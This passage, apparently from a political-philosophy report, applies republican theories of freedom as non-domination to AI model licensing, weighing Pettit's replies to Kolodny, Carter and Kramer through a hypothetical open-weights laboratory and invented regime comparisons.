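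These replies defeat the claim that everybody dominates everybody. The customers in a café do not dominate a stranger who walks in merely because they outnumber her. But the replies also make people's freedom depend partly on whether their enemies have coordinated. Lovett and Pettit admit that the three masters could easily come to an understanding, and that the slave therefore has good reason to fear them. They insist that the masters do not dominate him until they reach one, though this distinction may not reassure the slave much. Republicans must also say how difficult it has to be for people to gang up, and which unlikely threats they may ignore. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for us to be sure.

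Lovett and Pettit also concede that some groups dominate people without doing anything. In the American South of the early twentieth century, the white customers of a café might all have known that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the rest would back him up, and this gave them power over that customer even when nobody spoke.

A small AI developer competing with a few very large ones is in some ways closer to the café case than to the park case. The large companies know what the others want and can afford to hire lobbyists and form a trade association. If they can reliably get the rules they ask for, they do not need to overcome the obstacles that keep the jogger safe.

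A bigger gap in the replies is that they deal mainly with people who would have to break the law or the constitution, whereas the outvoted developer is worried about a lawful majority. Nobody is imprisoned for voting to ban a type of model, and legislatures exist to help people act together. Ingham and Lovett (2022) argue in *Domination and democratic legislation* that creating an authority to make laws "always creates a new site of domination", however democratic it is, though they still defend democratic procedures. *Domination and Enforcement*, another response to Simpson's challenge, calls it "an unfortunate fact" that state enforcement can be morally justified.

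This may be the most honest position for a republican to take. It means giving up Pettit's hope that the state could interfere with people without dominating them. An accountable licensing authority would still take some freedom from the people it refused, and its defenders would have to show that it took less than an unaccountable one would, or that it prevented something worse. Republicans could still explain what was wrong with the June letter to Anthropic, but they could no longer claim that a developer refused through a fair process had lost no freedom.

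### Whose inferior is the loser?

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what people object to. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that non-domination is unattainable and proposes a different ideal, which Pettit sets out before criticising it. Applied to licensing, Kolodny's argument runs like this:

1. What people chiefly object to in slavery and caste is that these arrangements set one person beneath another, which he calls subordination.
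2. Nobody can be inferior to a state, because it makes no sense to rank a person against an organisation. But people can be inferior to the officials who run it.
3. Officials are not superior to citizens if they act only for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules, answer to the public and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence them.
4. A developer that loses under such officials is subject to a power it does not control, but the people who work there are nobody's inferiors.

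This has three attractions. Kolodny's requirements for officials look much like the seven conditions, he does not have to claim that the loser controls anything, and he can explain why an unexplained order is more insulting than a published rule with the same effect.

Pettit answers both Kolodny's case against non-domination and Kolodny's case for an alternative. Kolodny, drawing on Simpson, argued that any people strong enough to check the state would dominate each of its own members. Pettit replies by comparing a town council with the lifeguards it hires. The council can make a new plan for any danger that arises, while the lifeguards have a few set routines, for a swimmer with cramp or one caught in a current. Pettit thinks the people are like the lifeguards, with routines for voting, suing and protesting but none for persecuting one citizen. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of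 the road jointly avoid collisions, but this gives them no means of jointly attacking cyclists.

Kolodny objects that the people would only have to stop checking the state, which could then persecute for them. Pettit answers that the people have no routine for stopping together either. That seems right about the people, but a legislature is much more like the council. It can make a new plan for dealing with an unpopular group of developers whenever it meets, and voters can elect it on a promise to do so. Pettit would rely on the courts and the rule of law to stop the legislature from singling anyone out, but a rule written in general terms can often burden a small group.

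Pettit argues more successfully against replacing the concept of domination with that of subordination. As he reads Kolodny, subordination depends partly on how people behave and feel, so it can end without any change in who has power. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald meant entirely well and regretted the power that law and custom gave him over his wife, Nora would no longer be subordinate, though he would still have that power. By the same reasoning, the head of a licensing agency could have unlimited discretion and subordinate nobody, if he used it fairly and took no pride in it.

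Kolodny might reply that the law should force officials to meet his requirements. Pettit says it is not absolutely clear whether Kolodny means this. If he does, his ideal and the republican one would call for similar institutions, at least in dealings between officials and the public. But Kolodny also leaves open whether a state needs to give people equal influence, and a republican could not accept that.

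Pettit's reply has a drawback too, because he has to allow that subordination may be a separate wrong. A developer could be safe from arbitrary power and still have a grievance if the hearing officers treated its staff as cranks. Pettit seems content with this. He describes non-domination and non-subordination as different ideals, each with its own attractions, and claims to have given only limited support to his own side.

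### A refusal that might be bad luck

Pettit judges the outvoted developer's complaint by the tough-luck test, which is whether the developer can regard the decision as bad luck or has reason to see a hostile or indifferent will behind it. In his 2026 paper, he specifies that a decision can pass the test even if officials were hostile, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without their hostility. Losers do not have to agree that the result was bad luck, since they can be wrong about this, and they may keep campaigning to reverse it.

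A hypothetical laboratory with five staff publishes the weights of its models so that anyone can run them for free. The law forbids anyone to release a model above a certain size unless they could withdraw it within a day if it proved dangerous. Companies that run models on their own servers can easily comply, but the laboratory cannot, because nobody can recall weights that others have copied. The large companies proposed this rule and supplied some of its wording. The laboratory asked for an exception for models that passed a safety test, but the legislature voted it down, as it does whenever open developers ask for something. The authority then refused the laboratory a licence, and the tribunal upheld the refusal.

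So far this could be bad luck. Suppose that the companies made their proposals in public, that legislators gave the laboratory's proposal the same attention, and that independent scientists supported the rule because a mistake with published weights is permanent. Suppose also that the legislature would have passed the rule without the companies' help. The companies gained from the rule, but people are allowed to suggest a good rule that benefits them. The table changes one of these facts at a time.

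| What changes | Still bad luck? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked email shows that one company backed the rule to get rid of open models | Yes | The legislature would have passed it anyway, for reasons everyone can recognise |
| Legislators favoured the exception until the companies threatened to stop funding their campaigns | No | The companies' money gave them more than an equal share of influence |
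| Scientists find that models of this size are harmless, and legislators keep the rule to protect the companies' investments | No | The only remaining reason serves the companies |
| The authority waives the rule for a large company that publishes weights | No, unless the tribunal corrects it | The authority is choosing whom to bind |
| An appeal to the tribunal costs $2 million | No | The laboratory has a right it cannot afford to use |
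| Legislators stop reading the laboratory's evidence because they never need its supporters' votes | No | They have become indifferent to it |

The regime could formally meet all seven conditions in both the campaign money case and the expensive appeal case, because the conditions omit Pettit's safeguards against the influence of the rich. A republican who wanted the laboratory to accept its defeat would have to add limits on political spending and some help with the cost of appeals.

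The leaked email gives the least comfortable result. The laboratory would have proof that a rival wanted to destroy it, but under Pettit's test the refusal would still count as bad luck. The same would be true if an official had written the email, provided that a fair process would have ended the same way. Since 1977, American courts have applied a similar rule when public employees say they lost their jobs for speaking out, under which the employer can win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The burden of proof is on the employer, and a licensing law should likewise put it on the authority, because a laboratory with five staff could hardly show what a legislature would have done in other circumstances.

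Repeated defeat is harder to interpret. If nine voters in ten are afraid of open models, the laboratory will lose every fair vote on the subject, so its defeats are no evidence of hostility. Ten tails in a row, by contrast, would make you suspect the coin, because a fair coin produces that run only about once in a thousand tries. "Luck" is an odd word for a vote whose result everyone could predict, but for Pettit the important question is whether an ill or indifferent will was needed to produce that result.

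The laboratory is also a permanent minority on only one subject. Its staff may be in the majority on taxes or schools, and they can change jobs, while members of a persecuted religion may lose on nearly everything that matters to them and should not have to give up their faith to start winning. What the minority keeps losing matters too. Pettit requires a legitimate state to protect everyone's basic liberties against its own power to interfere at will, so a state whose majority voted away freedom of worship would fail his test even if it had listened to the minority. If publishing a model were a basic liberty, the laboratory would have the same kind of complaint. If some models are too dangerous for publishing them to be a basic liberty, the laboratory has a right only to a fair decision about which ones they are.

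A rural clinic that relied on the laboratory's free models and cannot afford a commercial one may lose more from the refusal than the laboratory does. If the clinic's objections got the same fair treatment, the result under Pettit's test would be the same, because the test depends on how officials and legislators reached the decision, not on how much anyone lost by it.

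## Does checking compliance make the objection an empirical one?

Whether the small laboratory could put its refusal down to bad luck depended on facts, such as whether campaign money had changed legislators' minds. This may look like a retreat. Republicans began by objecting to arbitrary power however well officials use it, which sounded like a principle that no evidence could touch. They then accepted licensing on condition that its checks work. A sceptic could argue as follows:

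1. Republicans accept a licensing authority if the people under it effectively control it.
2. Whether they control it depends on how officials, courts and legislatures behave.
3. Evidence can settle how they behave.
4. So the republican objection is one more empirical claim about particular regimes, like the claim that licensing slows research.

### Outcomes and facts

The sceptic confuses independence from outcomes with independence from all facts. An objection that good results do not answer can still depend on facts of another kind.

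Suppose a slave learns that his master has resolved never to punish him. A republican would say he is still a slave. Suppose he learns instead that a previous owner legally freed him ten years ago and that the courts will enforce the document. He has learned a fact in both cases, but only the document ends his complaint, because it changes who has power over him.

The same goes for an authority that reviewed two hundred models and blocked only the three dangerous ones. Its record is an outcome, so a republican can ignore it when asking whether the authority dominates anyone. But if it turns out that an independent tribunal could have reversed any of those decisions, the republican has to take that into account.

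In his 2006 reply to McMahon, Pettit calls it a "factual question" whether interference is subject to suitable controls. He thinks people with different values could in principle agree on the answer and disagree only about how bad the domination was. For example, people who disagree about drinking can agree that Bob is not keeping Andrea's cupboard keys on a whim if they know about her instructions.

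So the sceptic is right that nobody can conclude that a particular regime dominates people without examining it, and that republicans have no case against licensing as such. But proving that licensing prevented an epidemic does not answer the objection, because it shows at most that the domination was worth it.

### Four questions

Anyone who says that an authority has arbitrary power over developers is answering four questions at once, and only two of them are factual.

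- **Which account of arbitrary power is right?** This is a philosophical question. Court records cannot show whether known rules, popular control or people's interests matter most.
- **What does the law provide?** This is mostly a matter of reading documents. Anyone can check that ECRA exempts export controls from ordinary judicial review, though lawyers may disagree about an unclear clause.
- **Would the checks hold against a hostile officeholder?** This calls for a prediction about how judges, civil servants and legislators would behave under pressure.
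- **How much remaining risk is tolerable?** This is a value judgement, because no check is perfect.

Arguments about licensing go wrong when people answer a different question from the one asked. If a critic points out that a statute lets the secretary ban any model, replying that the secretary would never do so doesn't address the objection. Likewise, a critic who finds a right of appeal in the statute should not assume that a determined secretary would respect it.

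### What McMahon's charge leaves standing

If McMahon was right in 2005 that whatever a suitable procedure allows is non-arbitrary, republican theory could not guide a licensing board's choices, and checking a regime would amount to checking whether it followed the procedure. Following the procedure would make any result it allowed non-arbitrary, just as tossing a fair coin makes either result fair.

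Pettit replied that a good procedure approves measures because they are already non-arbitrary. He added that republicans may have grounds for complaint even when the state has followed every procedure. The state may track people's interests badly, or it may lack the authority to act because citizens do not share an interest in acting or cannot agree that anyone is being dominated. It may also be unable to stop one private party from dominating another, as when police intervention makes a violent home worse. An AI authority could easily be ineffective in this way if a company's model had already spread to thousands of computers.

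This gives republican theory some implications for policy, but I think McMahon's charge still holds for much of it. Two countries could have the same elections, courts and rights of appeal, while one licenses models above 10^25 operations and the other above 10^26. Both may pass the republican test, so it gives little help in choosing between the thresholds. That is not a serious defect in a test of who controls the authority, but it does mean that the test can't yield a whole licensing statute.

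The word "suitable" also involves a moral judgment. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, point out that by control Pettit means control that everyone shares equally, not personal control. That is a moral view about how much control each person should have, so two people could agree on every fact about a tribunal and still disagree about whether it gives a developer enough control. Facts can therefore settle the matter, as Pettit claims, only after people have agreed on a standard, much as doctors can agree that a patient has a fever once they have chosen a threshold temperature.

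### Possibility or probability

Suppose everyone agrees that a minister could block a model at will, and that he almost certainly won't. Pettit and Skinner think the unchecked power is enough to make developers unfree. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how likely interference is.

They count the combinations of actions open to a person. A developer may be able to criticise the government or release a model, but not both, because an angry official would block the release. She has lost the freedom to do both even if she keeps quiet and nobody ever interferes with her. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, argues that this captures everything republicans have noticed about domination without a new definition of freedom.

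Republicans reply that this gets the order of explanation wrong. Pettit wants the state to make arbitrary interference "inaccessible", not just improbable. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their view, a slave's exposure to interference is a contingent matter of likelihood. Pettit thinks this doesn't adequately explain why the slave is unfree.

The two sides usually agree about actual slaves and tyrants. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, observes that they may agree because power and unfreedom are fundamentally the same, or because the two are different but tend to occur together. If they are different, one should occur without the other in some unusual cases. Kramer's example is a recluse who is far stronger than all his neighbours but too diffident ever to take advantage of it. The neighbours do not adjust their behaviour to suit him, and Kramer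 thinks it distorts the situation to say that he has severely reduced their freedom.

A master like that is hard to imagine. Carter and Shnayderman say he would have to be extremely unlikely ever to interfere with the slave, sell him, or die without arranging to free him, and yet refuse to free him now. A licensing office might come closer to this case, since a statute can contain a power that nobody thinks of using. But the officials change every few years, so the current officials' restraint offers little security.

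Carter and Shnayderman have a better example in the Patriot Act. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The act gave officials powers over both men, but they were much more likely to use them on Musa. The example is aimed at a theory that says any possible constraint reduces freedom, whether arbitrary or not, and so treats the two men alike. Pettit can distinguish their situations, because for him domination comes in degrees. An official who would suffer politically for blocking a popular company, but not an unpopular one, has more power over the unpopular one.

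The republican view has its own problem with improbable events. However good a constitution is, somebody might take over the state and rule at will, so Carter and Shnayderman conclude that on Pettit's view nobody is ever free. Kramer similarly argues that the rule of law lasts only as long as officials are willing to uphold it. For example, a court order stops a minister only if civil servants and the police obey the court.

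Pettit answers by treating existing powers differently from future ones. If someone already has an unchecked power, every possible use of it counts, but if they would first have to acquire the power, only likely cases count. The power to send Anthropic a letter existed on June 11, 2026, so it counted, however unlikely the letter seemed. A plot to abolish the courts counts only if it is reasonably likely.

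A secretary who might defy a court falls between these cases. He already has the office and the staff, but his subordinates would have to break the law with him. Whether he has the power now or would still have to gain it depends on what they would do. So even someone who thinks unchecked power is enough has to predict how the subordinates would act.

### How remote can a threat be?

The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. The general never meant to fire them, and the people within range had never heard of him. Gaus accepted that the general made these people a little less secure, but thought it absurd to say they became freer when he gave the missiles up.

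Lovett and the philosopher Christopher McCammon would say that the general dominated nobody, because domination requires a social relationship in which people take account of one another. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this reply, since people can depend on someone they do not know exists, and accepts that the general made them less free. It counts a remote threat only if it comes from intentional action, could damage someone's standing as a citizen, and could arise without a drastic change in human psychology or society. Such threats serve as a "litmus test" for institutions. The general's case suggests that nobody was keeping proper track of old weapons, a problem governments can address.

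Before June 12, most developers would probably have considered an export letter shutting off a public AI model a remote threat too. But a lawyer applying the litmus test could already have seen from ECRA that an official could send one without facing ordinary judicial review. Carter and Kramer could fairly reply that developers had merely underestimated the probability, but it is much harder to estimate what officials will want next year than to read what a statute lets them do now.

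Removing every remote threat would be expensive and possibly undesirable. Voters could not change protections that no future government could weaken, and the paper on distant threats acknowledges that this strains the republican demand for popular control. List's *Republican freedom and the rule of law* (2006) finds a similar trade-off between the scope and robustness of people's freedom, or roughly how much interference they escape and how securely they escape it.

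Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" as a guide to how much protection is enough. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He designed it for relations between citizens, but for a licensing authority one could ask whether a developer could attack the head of the agency in a newspaper one day and apply for a licence the next without good reason to worry. The developer's actual feelings would not settle whether the agency was dominating anyone, since developers can be too nervous or too reckless. Reasonable people will still disagree about how small a risk has to be before worrying about it is unreasonable.

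### Two regimes with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. In Regime A, nobody can review an order to block a model, but the officials are careful. A developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of a wrongful block, which lasts the whole year. In Regime B, the officials are careless and the chance is 10 per cent, but a tribunal always ends a wrongful block after 60 days. A developer can expect to lose this many days a year:

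- Regime A: 0.01 × 365 = 3.65 days
- Regime B: 0.10 × 60 = 6 days

Someone who measures freedom by expected interference will prefer A, but a republican will prefer B, because a developer in A stays in business only as long as the officials choose to leave it alone. In B, no official can keep a developer closed for more than 60 days, though that is still a long time to be at an official's mercy. If the tribunal needed only 36 days, the expected loss in B would fall to 3.6 days and both would prefer B.

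Now suppose the tribunal succeeds only one time in ten, and the other wrongful blocks last all year. The average block in B then lasts 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 365 = 334.5 days, and the expected loss is about 33 days a year. People who count days prefer A by a wide margin. The republican no longer has much reason to prefer B, because B's officials can nearly always do as they like. Pettit allows that non-interference can help compare regimes that do equally well or badly on republican grounds, so the republican would probably choose A as well.

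The table shows this change and three others. Each row starts again from the original numbers.

| What changes | Days lost in A | Days lost in B | Better by expected days | Better for a republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 6 | A | B |
| B's officials become twice as careless | 3.65 | 12 | A | B |
| B's tribunal can only give advice, which the present minister always takes | 3.65 | 6 | A | Neither has a real check, so probably A |
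| B's tribunal ends only one wrongful block in ten | 3.65 | 33.45 | A | Neither has much of a check, so probably A |
| In both regimes, there is a 5 per cent chance each year of hostile officials, who would wrongly block any given developer with a 50 per cent chance | 12.6 | 7.2 | B | B |

When B's officials become more careless, the outcome gets worse but the republican's preference stays the same. That preference does change when the tribunal loses its power to bind the minister, although the expected number of days is unaffected. The republican's preference therefore depends on facts about control, and the number of days matters only when neither regime is under control.

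The two sides agree when hostile officials are likely enough. With these numbers, someone who counts days will prefer B once the yearly chance of hostile officials exceeds about 1.5 per cent. Most countries change governments often enough for that to be a realistic worry. Kramer himself, as Carter and Shnayderman quote him, thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress.

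But the expected loss in B is 7.2 days only if hostile officials would obey the tribunal. If they ignored it and kept their blocks in place all year, the loss would rise to 14.8 days, and A would again have the lower expected loss. Both sides therefore need to know whether officials would obey the tribunal.

### Evidence that a check works

Pettit does not provide a list of measurements, and the four below are this report's own suggestion. They are meant to test whether people really control an authority, not whether it makes good decisions.

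The most important evidence is a reviewer overturning a decision that senior officials cared about, in favour of someone they disliked. Ten rulings about late paperwork would be weaker evidence. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic is good evidence of this kind because the president had personally ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

**Time to decision** is best compared with how long the measure lasts and how long the product stays valuable. An AI model stays valuable for a much shorter time than a reactor. Averages can hide the slow cases, which may be the ones that officials contested hardest.

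Someone should check whether officials restored access after a ruling against them, and whether they then got the same result under a different law. The FBI's improper searches show that officials don't always follow rules that a court has approved.

If third parties such as customers, neighbours or small research groups sometimes win their challenges, the right to contest decisions probably does not depend on wealth or on the agency's favour. As with nuclear licences, counting hearings is not enough to show this.

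An authority could do badly on some of these measures for innocent reasons. If outsiders never win, they may have brought only weak cases. A perfect record is even harder to interpret. If an authority has issued forty orders and no court has reversed any of them, the officials may have been careful, or the judges may have been timid. Developers may have been too poor or too frightened to sue, or officials may have withdrawn their worst orders before a judge could rule, as happened in Legion LegalTech's case. The surveillance court's approval rates were ambiguous for similar reasons.

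A clean record can count slightly against the court. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an effective court would reverse one order in fifty because the officials are careful, while a timid court would never reverse any. The effective court would have about a 45 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 40) of upholding all forty orders, and the timid court would be certain to uphold them. The clean record is therefore about twice as likely if the court is timid. A single reversal would rule out the timid court, and if the government obeyed the ruling, that would be some evidence that rulings bind.

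Better records would help. The authority could be required to log every order it threatened or withdrew, and independent experts could re-examine a random sample of closed cases. If they found that the court had upheld wrongful blocks, the clean record could not be due only to careful officials. An anonymous survey could ask developers which projects they had dropped for fear of the authority. Researchers could also track what happened to companies that had just criticised the government.

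All this evidence would come from the officials who had held office so far, and a hostile one might not have taken office yet. A new regime would have no record, so people could only read its statute and look at how similar bodies had behaved. Somebody must bear the burden of proof in the meantime, and the evidence does not determine who. A republican would put it on the authority, which has the power and most of the documents.
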